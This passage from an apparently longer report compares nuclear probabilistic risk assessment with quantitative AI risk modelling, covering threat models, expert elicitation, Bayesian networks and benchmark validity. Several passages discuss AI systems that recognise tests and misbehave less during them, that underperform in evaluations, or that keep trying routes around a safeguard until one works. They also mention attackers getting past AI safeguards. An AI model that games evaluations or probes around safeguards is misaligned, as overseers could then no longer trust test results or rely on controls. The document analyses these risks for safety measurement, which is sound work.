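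A diesel generator cannot distinguish a monthly test from a blackout, but ordinary software can be programmed to recognise a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI system might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Suppose an AI system recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *q* in the tests it recognises and at rate *p* in the others. Suppose also that it never mistakes real use for a test, so that *p* is its rate in use. Then

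measured rate = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

If the system never misbehaves in a test it recognises, *q* is zero. If it also recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is a tenth of the true rate. On the NRC's scale, a factor of ten separates an important precursor from a significant one.

Running more tests of the same kind does not help. After 30,000 tests without a failure, an analyst would normally be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. If the system had recognised nine in ten of them as tests, only about 3,000 would have been informative, and the analyst could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. Tests could also overstate the failure rate, if a system treated them as harmless exercises and did things in them that it would not do in real use.

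Testers can try to estimate *r* by making some tests more realistic than others and comparing the results. They can also check common kinds of misbehaviour against records of real use. Test recognition is therefore a gap in present knowledge that these methods could narrow, as long as the system gives some sign of it. If a system recognised every test and never showed it, testers could not learn *p* from any number of tests. They would have to rely on real use or on evidence from inside the system.

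### A design that stays still

Nuclear analysts can pool decades of data because plants change slowly, although even the failure rate of diesel generators has changed over time. Digital equipment changes faster, and Porthin and colleagues note that new components and software updates leave analysts with a weaker basis for their estimates than they had with older technology.

AI systems change even faster. Wisakanto and colleagues say that further training, new releases and, in advanced cases, the AI itself can change how a system makes decisions. They compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. A system that keeps a memory of earlier tasks also changes as people use it, so two copies may soon differ.

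However, analysts need many trials, and these do not have to take years. All the emergency generators at US reactors make only a few thousand attempts to start a year. A developer can run an AI system through that many short tasks in a day, and could have a good estimate of the rate of some simple error long before the next version appears. Other data come more slowly. Nobody can speed up a laboratory study of whether novices grow a virus more successfully with an AI system's help, and the system may be out of date by the time the study ends.

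AI fails to meet this condition mostly because of how companies choose to work. A developer could freeze a version for two years, although competition makes that unlikely. It could also check whether failure rates from one version predict those of the next. If they did, analysts could keep using the old data, as nuclear analysts do when a plant replaces a pump.

### Nobody choosing the path

The ASP programme meets this condition partly because the NRC excludes security-related event reports from it. The NRC scores an event in which wind brings down a plant's power lines, but presumably not one in which a saboteur cuts them, even though the same diesel generators have to start in both cases.

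In the invented plant, a 90-day outage of a diesel generator scored only about 8 × 10⁻⁶, because outside power was unlikely to fail in that time. An attacker who knew about the outage could cut the power lines while it lasted. The probability of core damage would then be 1.2 × 10⁻³, about 150 times higher, even if the attacker touched nothing else.

#### The dispute over terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted PRA for terrorism. It used the formula

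risk = P(attack) × P(success, if attacked) × consequences

Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from a natural hazard or an engineered system.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed, because terrorists can study the defences and even the risk analysis before they act. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure. The attacker would then pick the middle one, making the ranking wrong.

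Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prevent 90% of the deaths from one plan or 80% of the deaths from both. Under a simple analysis, the defender expects plan B and defends only against that. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it will not and switch to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

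Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox give an invented record of attacks.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack A looks four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but only because elite attackers usually chose it. Both elite and less skilled attackers succeed more often with B. If the defender protects against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate roughly doubles. An AI developer that counts successful misuse by method could similarly misjudge which method is more dangerous if skilled users happened to prefer one.

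Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on such toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack.

Brown and Cox are right about the formula, but their examples do not rule out PRA altogether. In their two-plan example, a defender who knew the attacker could investigate plan B could add that step to an event tree, and ordinary probabilities would then give the right answer. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. For cases where the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, they recommend using a range of probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss.

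The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) takes a similar middle position. It says that intelligent, adaptive adversaries are one of the features that make traditional methods hard to apply, but that PRA can explore how such adversaries interact. It also says that risk analysis can be useful for narrower questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing will pick up a given level of radiation.

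#### Who does the choosing in AI

Some AI accidents happen without the AI looking for a weakness, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder. Analysts could study such errors much as they study failed pumps.

Misuse is different because a person chooses the target, the method and the moment. Terrorism poses the same difficulty, and more research cannot fully remove it. Research can narrow the range of probabilities, but publishing a single figure may change what attackers do. An analyst can still ask how likely a particular safeguard is to stop a particular method.

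The AI system may also search for weaknesses itself, which has no equivalent in a plant. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a system can discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not expect. The system need not be malicious to do this. Suppose a safeguard fails against one approach in 100, and an agent keeps trying different approaches to finish its task. After 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting through. An event tree that gave the safeguard a 1% failure probability would greatly understate this risk.

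Unlike people who defend against terrorists, AI developers can run the same system against their own safeguards thousands of times and see which routes around them it finds. If the system searches as hard in a test as it would in use, the shortfall is mostly a lack of knowledge that developers could still gain.

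## AI threat models as the missing risk model

Threat models are the closest thing in AI to the paths through an event tree, but most don't include probabilities for the steps. Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to add them, and one has produced numbers.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method. The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, and they keep a small number that are plausible and mostly resemble past attacks.

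The analyst then breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The analyst further divides the chance of success into a chain of steps that an expert could estimate one by one. In the third step, the analyst uses past cases and statistics to estimate every factor as it would be without AI.

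Multiplying the four factors gives an expected yearly loss. Suppose 100 attackers make five attempts each a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by 20% each, the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected loss more than doubles to about $4.75 million, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

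For the fourth step, the analyst needs a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence for a factor. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores because they are easy to collect for any AI system. They also considered incident reports, which the ASP programme relies on, but found them too scarce.

The fifth step connects the benchmark to the factor by asking experts a hypothetical question. If an AI system could reliably solve this benchmark task and all the easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones, how likely would an attacker using it be to complete this step of the attack? The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and revise them.

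#### Combining the experts' ranges

In the last step, the analyst combines these ranges. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to each probability, a curve between 0 and 1 that can be skewed in either direction. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and she is 80% confident that the true figure is between 10% and 40%. Beta(3, 9) fits well, because it peaks at 20% and has 79% of its area between those limits. Its average is 25%, higher than her best guess, because her range extends further above 20% than below it. Over five steps with this same distribution, multiplying the averages gives a result about three times as high as multiplying the best guesses.

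For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, which is a stretched version of the curve. If it runs from *a* to *b* and peaks at *m*, its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. For a range of 50 to 450 attackers with a peak at 100, the average is 150.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

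The spread leaves out some important uncertainties. The experts estimate averages. Murray and colleagues think this probably understates the risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They also set the leak term, the usual allowance for paths missing from the model, to zero. Hunter's 90% range for the Duane Arnold storm had a similar gap.

To check whether reviewers would catch bad numbers, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This suggests experts can spot gross errors, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers.

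### Nine types of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. It took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 broad categories, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

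Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it private. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions in the roles of five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

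In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with AI systems as good as the best of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for the amateurs' deceptive emails. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks they used. AI systems have improved since October 2025, so the second set of estimates may now be more relevant. Murray and colleagues offer the sizes of the increases as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on them.

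In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would slow or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of how they gave their estimates. Some baseline estimates had a long upper tail, which the simulated experts often replaced with a narrower, more even range. That lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

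The small-business scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, gives the best idea of how uncertain the results are. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and in some cases the human experts' increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be too low. By comparison, most of the alternative assumptions at Duane Arnold spanned only about a factor of three.

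The human experts' estimates were not a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, possibly because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor regardless of the AI system's capability.

There is little data even for the baseline. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, and victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. NRC analysts can count how often diesel generators fail to start, but a cybersecurity analyst seldom knows how many attacks were attempted.

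### A network for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to judge when an AI system has made the risk of cyberattacks intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. In their example, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email depends partly on the AI system's writing skill and the victim's email filtering.

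An analyst would break the threshold into such factors, draw the arrows between them, and fill in the tables from test results, incident data and expert opinion. Software would then calculate how likely the overall risk is to be low, medium, high or intolerable, and recalculate when new evidence arrived.

An analyst can add expert opinion to the network as if it were a small set of data. Suppose experts expect employees to open 30% of a certain kind of email, and the analyst counts this opinion as ten observed emails, three of them opened. If employees then open 12 out of 100 such emails in a trial, the combined estimate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 100), or about 14%.

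The network can also work backward from an effect to its likely cause. Suppose AI writes 30% of malicious emails, and employees open half of those and a tenth of the rest. If an email was opened, there is a 68% chance that AI wrote it.

Working backward in this way would help an analyst learn from an incident, but it would not produce a precursor score. The last factor in the network is the overall level of risk, so entering an incident would give the analyst an estimate of how dangerous the AI system is. A precursor score measures how close that one incident came to the end state.

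Jackson and colleagues have so far built only small, illustrative networks. They found plenty of published information about deceptive emails, but no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Larger networks also need many more probabilities. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes, unless the analyst simplifies the probability table.

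### Bands instead of single figures

Wisakanto and colleagues give up precision to cover more hazards. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their framework, "PRA for AI", includes a hazard taxonomy with four top-level categories: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can interact with, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category divides into groups, then single characteristics, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards.

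An assessor considers one characteristic of the AI system at a time, such as knowledge of psychology. The assessor supposes that this characteristic is as strong as it could plausibly be, holds everything else constant, and asks what harm becomes possible. The harm can come from things the system does well, such as deceiving people, as well as from its mistakes. The assessor then traces a path from the system to the harm, chooses a severity band and a likelihood band, and records the reasons. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

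The bands span orders of magnitude because there is little or no history from which to calculate exact probabilities. For likelihood, according to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the formula

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts the three terms between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01. Each range covers a factor of ten, but their product covers a factor of a thousand, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. On the NRC's scale, 10⁻⁶ is the lowest score that counts as a precursor, and 10⁻³ is a significant precursor. With ranges this wide, the assessor could tell an extreme hazard from a trivial one, but could rarely tell which of two serious incidents came closer to disaster.

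### Scoring an invented attack

All three methods assess an AI system or a type of attack, while a precursor score applies to a single event. An analyst could still use a threat model to score an event. As an abstract example, suppose an attack needs five steps in order, and completing the fifth is the end state. The table gives an average attacker's chance of success at each step. The last two columns will be used later.

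| Step | Average attacker | Skilled (20% of attackers) | Unskilled (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If the steps are independent, the chance that an attempt completes all five is the product of the first column of probabilities, 0.0008. Now suppose investigators discover an attack that completed three steps and then stopped. The analyst treats those three as certain and multiplies the other two:

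score = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The attack had a 2% chance of reaching the end state. The calculation excludes the number of attackers and how many attempts they make, because this attempt has already happened. If a safeguard blocked the fourth step, the analyst still uses 0.2 for that step, just as ASP analysts count a diesel generator's chance of failing even when it worked.

The same model can score a fault that no attacker is known to have used. Suppose the third step is getting past a developer's filter, and a software error disables the filter for 30 days. With 60 attempts a year, the analyst expects about five during that time. Each attempt has a 0.004 chance of succeeding with the filter off and a 0.0008 chance with it on, so the fault adds about 5 × 0.0032, or 0.016 expected successful attacks. This resembles the NRC's calculation for a broken diesel generator, except that attackers who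 noticed the fault might make more attempts.

#### When the steps are correlated

An attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled and the rest are not, with the chances in the last two columns. The average for each step is exactly the same as before. But among attackers who complete three steps, nine in ten are skilled, so the score becomes

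score = 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The score has risen from 2% to 16%, although the event and the average probabilities are the same. If investigators can identify the attacker, the score becomes 18% for a skilled attacker or 0.5% for an unskilled one.

Jackson and colleagues report in a September 2026 workshop paper that most current AI risk models assume the steps are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system's abilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps a lot with one step is likely to help with the next. Modelling every such link takes a lot of information, because five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten factors have 45.

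Murray and colleagues partly address this problem in their cyber models by asking experts how likely each step is if the previous one has succeeded. In the invented example, the correct answer for the fourth step is 55%, because most attackers who get that far are skilled, but an expert who thinks of an average attacker will answer 20%. The method accounts for correlation only if the experts themselves adjust for the higher skill of the remaining attackers.

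Their networks would also handle some real incidents poorly. They warn that the networks cannot calculate the chance of any one step given any other. An analyst could score an attack that had completed the first few steps in the model's order, but not one that had skipped a step or done it in an unusual way. Each step also either succeeds or fails, so the models cannot represent an attacker who gets in but leaves traces that make later detection more likely.

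### Threat models in company frameworks

AI developers already use threat models to set capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks as of January 2026. Most of these thresholds describe an ability. Google DeepMind's, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks, where uplift means the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

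Meta's framework is more like an event tree, because it starts from three outcomes: the automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and widespread financial harm through fraud. For each, it describes a scenario and the AI abilities that would make it possible. But it treats the threshold as either crossed or not, and it gives no probability of success for any step.

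Some frameworks do contain numbers. Magic, a smaller developer, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed counting a system as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why. These numbers measure how much an AI system helps an attacker, so they could inform one step of a risk model, but they do not give the probability of harm.

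The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign it are to model systemic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They are told to use "state of the art" methods, but a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues says the Code doesn't define these and finds no consensus on what they are. A company could presumably meet this requirement with either a written scenario or a full simulation.

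There have been real attacks to score. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Jackson and colleagues use both attacks to show how quickly the threat is changing, and suggest checking whether a risk model would have predicted them. That would test the model without scoring the attacks. The nine scenarios of Murray and colleagues give expected yearly losses rather than scores for individual attacks. A developer may have scored an incident privately, but the published methods serve other purposes.

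An analyst would first have to choose an end state. Both attackers stole data, so if the end state is data theft, the attacks were accidents, not precursors. If it is lasting damage to a power grid, they might be precursors with low scores. A capability threshold does not require this choice, because an attack is only evidence of whether the AI system has the capability.

### How threat models perform the six functions

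The three methods define different end states. Murray and colleagues measure damage in dollars, while Wisakanto and colleagues trace the harm to its effects on society. A successful attack is probably the closest of these models' outcomes to core damage, because it comes before most of the harm and investigators can often verify it.

An analyst could set a minimum score to decide which events count. In the invented chain, an attack that completes only the first step scores 0.0016, and half of all attempts complete at least that step. A threshold above 0.0016 would exclude routine attempts that stop there, much as the NRC's plant-specific thresholds exclude ordinary reactor trips.

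Within one scenario, the model ranks some events well even if its probabilities are poor, because an attack that completes four steps is closer to the end state than one that completes only three of those steps in the same way. Across scenarios, the ranking depends on the probability estimates. If the simulated experts' estimates for one scenario are several times too low and the human experts' estimates for another are not, the ranking may be wrong.

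Unlike the NRC's scores, the AI methods include the size of the harm. Murray and colleagues could therefore compare a theft with a blackout in dollars, and Wisakanto and colleagues could compare very different harms by severity band. Their estimates are also more uncertain, as are nuclear estimates that go beyond core damage.

Adding up risk estimates across scenarios works less well. Murray and colleagues say in their cyber report that they often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, so their nine scenarios cover only part of the risk from cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues let the categories in their taxonomy overlap so that assessors miss fewer hazards. That is sensible, but anyone who adds up the results may count the same harm twice.

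An AI developer would probably most want to know which safeguards remained, but the cyber models leave out the developer's own. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, because determined attackers can currently get past most of its safeguards. This is like leaving the diesel generators out of a nuclear plant's event tree because they sometimes fail. Murray and colleagues say the developer's safeguards could be added as one more probability, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They also leave out any new defences that the targets might adopt. The networks of Jackson and colleagues already include some of the target's defences, such as email filtering.

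In principle, a threat model with probabilities can therefore do everything the plant model does for precursor scoring. Its main weakness is the lack of evidence for the probabilities.

### Validation without accidents

Twenty-two experts discussed this weakness at the workshop, and researchers behind all three methods helped write the resulting paper. Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no catastrophes to compare the models' predictions with, and that the near misses that might be used instead are poorly documented. For example, databases of software flaws do not usually record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit a flaw. It is also becoming harder to measure how often attacks succeed without AI, because more attackers are using it.

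The workshop paper also warns that many current estimates may be only lower bounds, because analysts model a few scenarios out of a very large number. If sound estimates for the modelled scenarios together exceed a risk limit, the total risk does too. But a developer cannot use estimates below the limit to show that a system is safe, because the unmodelled scenarios may push the total above it.

#### What a trial can test

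Researchers can test some steps of a threat model with controlled uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one. They can then compare the results with the experts' estimates for that step. Suppose the experts predicted that AI would raise novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, and a trial with 50 people in each group found exactly that. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would still run from roughly 2 to 38 percentage points.

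Researchers also cannot learn from a trial of a single step whether the people who succeed at it would succeed at the next. They could find out by following the same people through several steps, but they cannot realistically run such trials with state intelligence services, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, or with AI systems that do not exist yet.

Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before uplift trials begin. Real attacks offer another test. One of their models predicts that the number of ransomware attacks of a certain type per attacker will rise sharply once AI systems can solve nearly all of one benchmark. The researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise occurred, that would be evidence against the model, but the cause of a rise would be harder to establish because AI systems and attackers' habits are changing at the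 same time.

Checking estimates against each other is easier but less convincing. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. This is a particular worry with simulated experts, because an AI system is then estimating the danger of AI systems. Benchmark scores can also introduce a shared error. If an AI system does worse in tests than it could, every scenario that relies on its scores will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty about this underperformance to outweigh any other uncertainty in their models once they include it.

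#### The case for a rough model

Defenders of these methods reply, as defenders of nuclear PRA do, that a model can be useful without predicting the total risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, building one forces people to state their assumptions, and shows where evidence is missing and which steps are hardest for an attacker. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage and still both show that one safeguard is worth more than another.

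Ranking safeguards this way works well for a simple chain. If a safeguard halves the chance of success at one step, it halves the total risk, however wrong the other probabilities are. But the ranking can be wrong if success at one step is correlated with success at another. In the invented example, suppose a new filter stops every unskilled attacker at the third step but no skilled ones. The average chance of success at that step falls from 0.2 to 0.12, so the estimated risk falls by 40% in a model that treats the steps as independent. The true cut is 0.3%, because nearly all the attackers who would have completed the attack are skilled. A safeguard that reduced every attacker's chances by a quarter would cut risk far more, but the rough model would rank it below the filter.

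The argument about assumptions is stronger, because people can correct a wrong ranking more easily when they can see what it depends on. The wrong assumption here is that skill does not matter, and a critic can find it in the model and change it. Workshop participants suggested recording every assumption and the evidence for it, and updating the model when a new type of attack contradicts an assumption. The NRC's analysts corrected their event trees in a similar way, but they had a steady supply of event reports.

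## Benchmark suites and theories of capability as substitutes

Benchmarks provide plenty of data, which threat models lack. If a score could serve as a proxy for closeness to harm, analysts would not have to guess the chance of success at each step of an attack.

But a benchmark ranks AI systems, not events as a precursor score does. To rank events, an analyst needs a model of which combinations of steps lead to the end state and how likely each combination is. Even a very good capability scale does not provide such a model. For example, even with an accurate failure rate for diesel generators, engineers cannot score a storm without knowing how many generators the plant has.

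In the invented five-step attack, attackers completed the first step half the time and the last step one time in ten. An AI system would double the chance of a complete attack if it made the first step certain, and multiply it by ten if it made the last step certain. In general, if attackers already complete a step with probability *p*, help with that step alone can multiply the total risk by at most 1/*p*, but a benchmark score doesn't measure *p*.

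### Asking experts to convert scores into risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to connect benchmark results to risk. In their scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to a large American company, installs malware (harmful software), spreads through the company's network, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in making and installing the malware, which professional forecasters had already put at 25% for a group without AI.

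The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It lists the fastest human team's solving time for each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts the same kind of hypothetical question as in their later cyber models. The experts had 15 minutes to answer, discuss their answers in one of two groups, and revise them.

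Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues dropped two of the seven who had misunderstood the questions. The table gives the average final estimates of the other five, three in group A and two in group B.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI system can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
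| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30 and 35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65%. For the hardest puzzle, the five individual answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average, 58%, is not close to any of them.

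Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that could solve such difficult puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas making real malware involves many connected ones. They also thought few criminals know how to use an AI system well. After the discussion, one expert in group B decided to focus less on how hard a puzzle was and more on whether it resembled a real network. The groups talked separately, so some of the gap may depend on who was in which group. But everyone considered the same hypothetical result, and more test data on the AI system would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues similarly think that more puzzles of this kind will not help.

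Harder puzzles were not always judged more dangerous either. Group A's average was lower for the third puzzle than for the second, although the third had taken the fastest team about three times as long. One expert thought the third puzzle was more tedious than creative, and therefore less relevant to malware.

On the hardest puzzle, group A's average is about 1.9 times group B's. The gap is about as large as in the dispute over Duane Arnold's diesels, but the cybersecurity experts had no operating records to settle their disagreement. If the two groups disagreed this much on each of five steps, their totals would differ by a factor of about 24.

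In their later cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks as key risk indicators and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They rejected most of the others because the questions were multiple-choice or an AI system graded the answers. Neither benchmark measures whether a system can deceive people, but Murray and colleagues also used the hacking scores for steps that involve deception because they had nothing better.

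### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

Group B was questioning construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. Only 53% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare AI systems.

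These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers published academic benchmarks, so developers' own tests for dangerous abilities may be better or worse. Still, the contrast with a diesel generator is large, because engineers test a generator by starting the same machine that the plant will need in a blackout.

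#### Right once or right every time

Some experts in the malware study asked whether the AI system could solve a puzzle every time or had solved it only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in the same family differ only in details such as names or layout. Eighteen AI systems answered each question six times.

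The five best systems got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to estimate how often a system would get 16 correct answers in a row, four on each of the four versions. The same five systems averaged 86%, so the failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%. Small differences on a single try also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer estimate.

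If a system were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best systems did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 systems, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions a system got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The exact percentages do not carry over to other tasks. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier system had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People also make mistakes on these questions, and without tools they answered 91% of the original ones correctly. But the difference between getting something right once and getting it right every time applies to any benchmark, and an analyst has to decide which of the two belongs in a risk model.

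That depends on the path. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, and in almost every family the best systems got at least one of the 16 answers right. A developer who relies on an AI monitor to catch every dangerous request needs it to be consistent, because an attacker needs it to fail only once. The same test results could therefore support a probability of success near 100% for a step the AI system carries out, and a much lower one for a safeguard built on the same system.

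#### Running out of scale

A benchmark also loses its value once the best systems solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the section saturated. The score would hardly change whether the next system was slightly or enormously better at mathematics.

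GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% by October 2025. Murray and colleagues chose unsaturated benchmarks for their risk models so that the models would cover AI systems better than those of the time, but the models can't represent any ability beyond solving the hardest puzzle. Once an AI system could do that, the estimated risk would stay the same however much more capable the system became. The NRC's scale doesn't have this problem because an event that damages the core scores 1, the highest possible probability.

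### Inferring abilities from many tests

A theory of capability would use a small number of abilities, rather than separate scores alone, to describe an AI system and predict what it can do on tasks it has never attempted. If the predictions were accurate, analysts could apply them to the steps of an attack.

Early theories of capability relied mainly on size. In 2020 researchers found neural scaling laws, which relate a system's size and training to how well it predicts text. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues left size out and inferred abilities from patterns in many benchmark scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main ability they found was still mostly a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a model that allows for measurement error, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. On data from a public leaderboard,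 this model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the 2024 approach.

#### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or working out what another person believes. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that does not need that ability or knowledge, and has no upper limit, although in practice everything from 5 upwards is grouped together.

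An AI system used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 AI systems. They define a system's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. An analyst can compare a system's abilities with a task's demands to predict whether the system will succeed and explain why. For example, if a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

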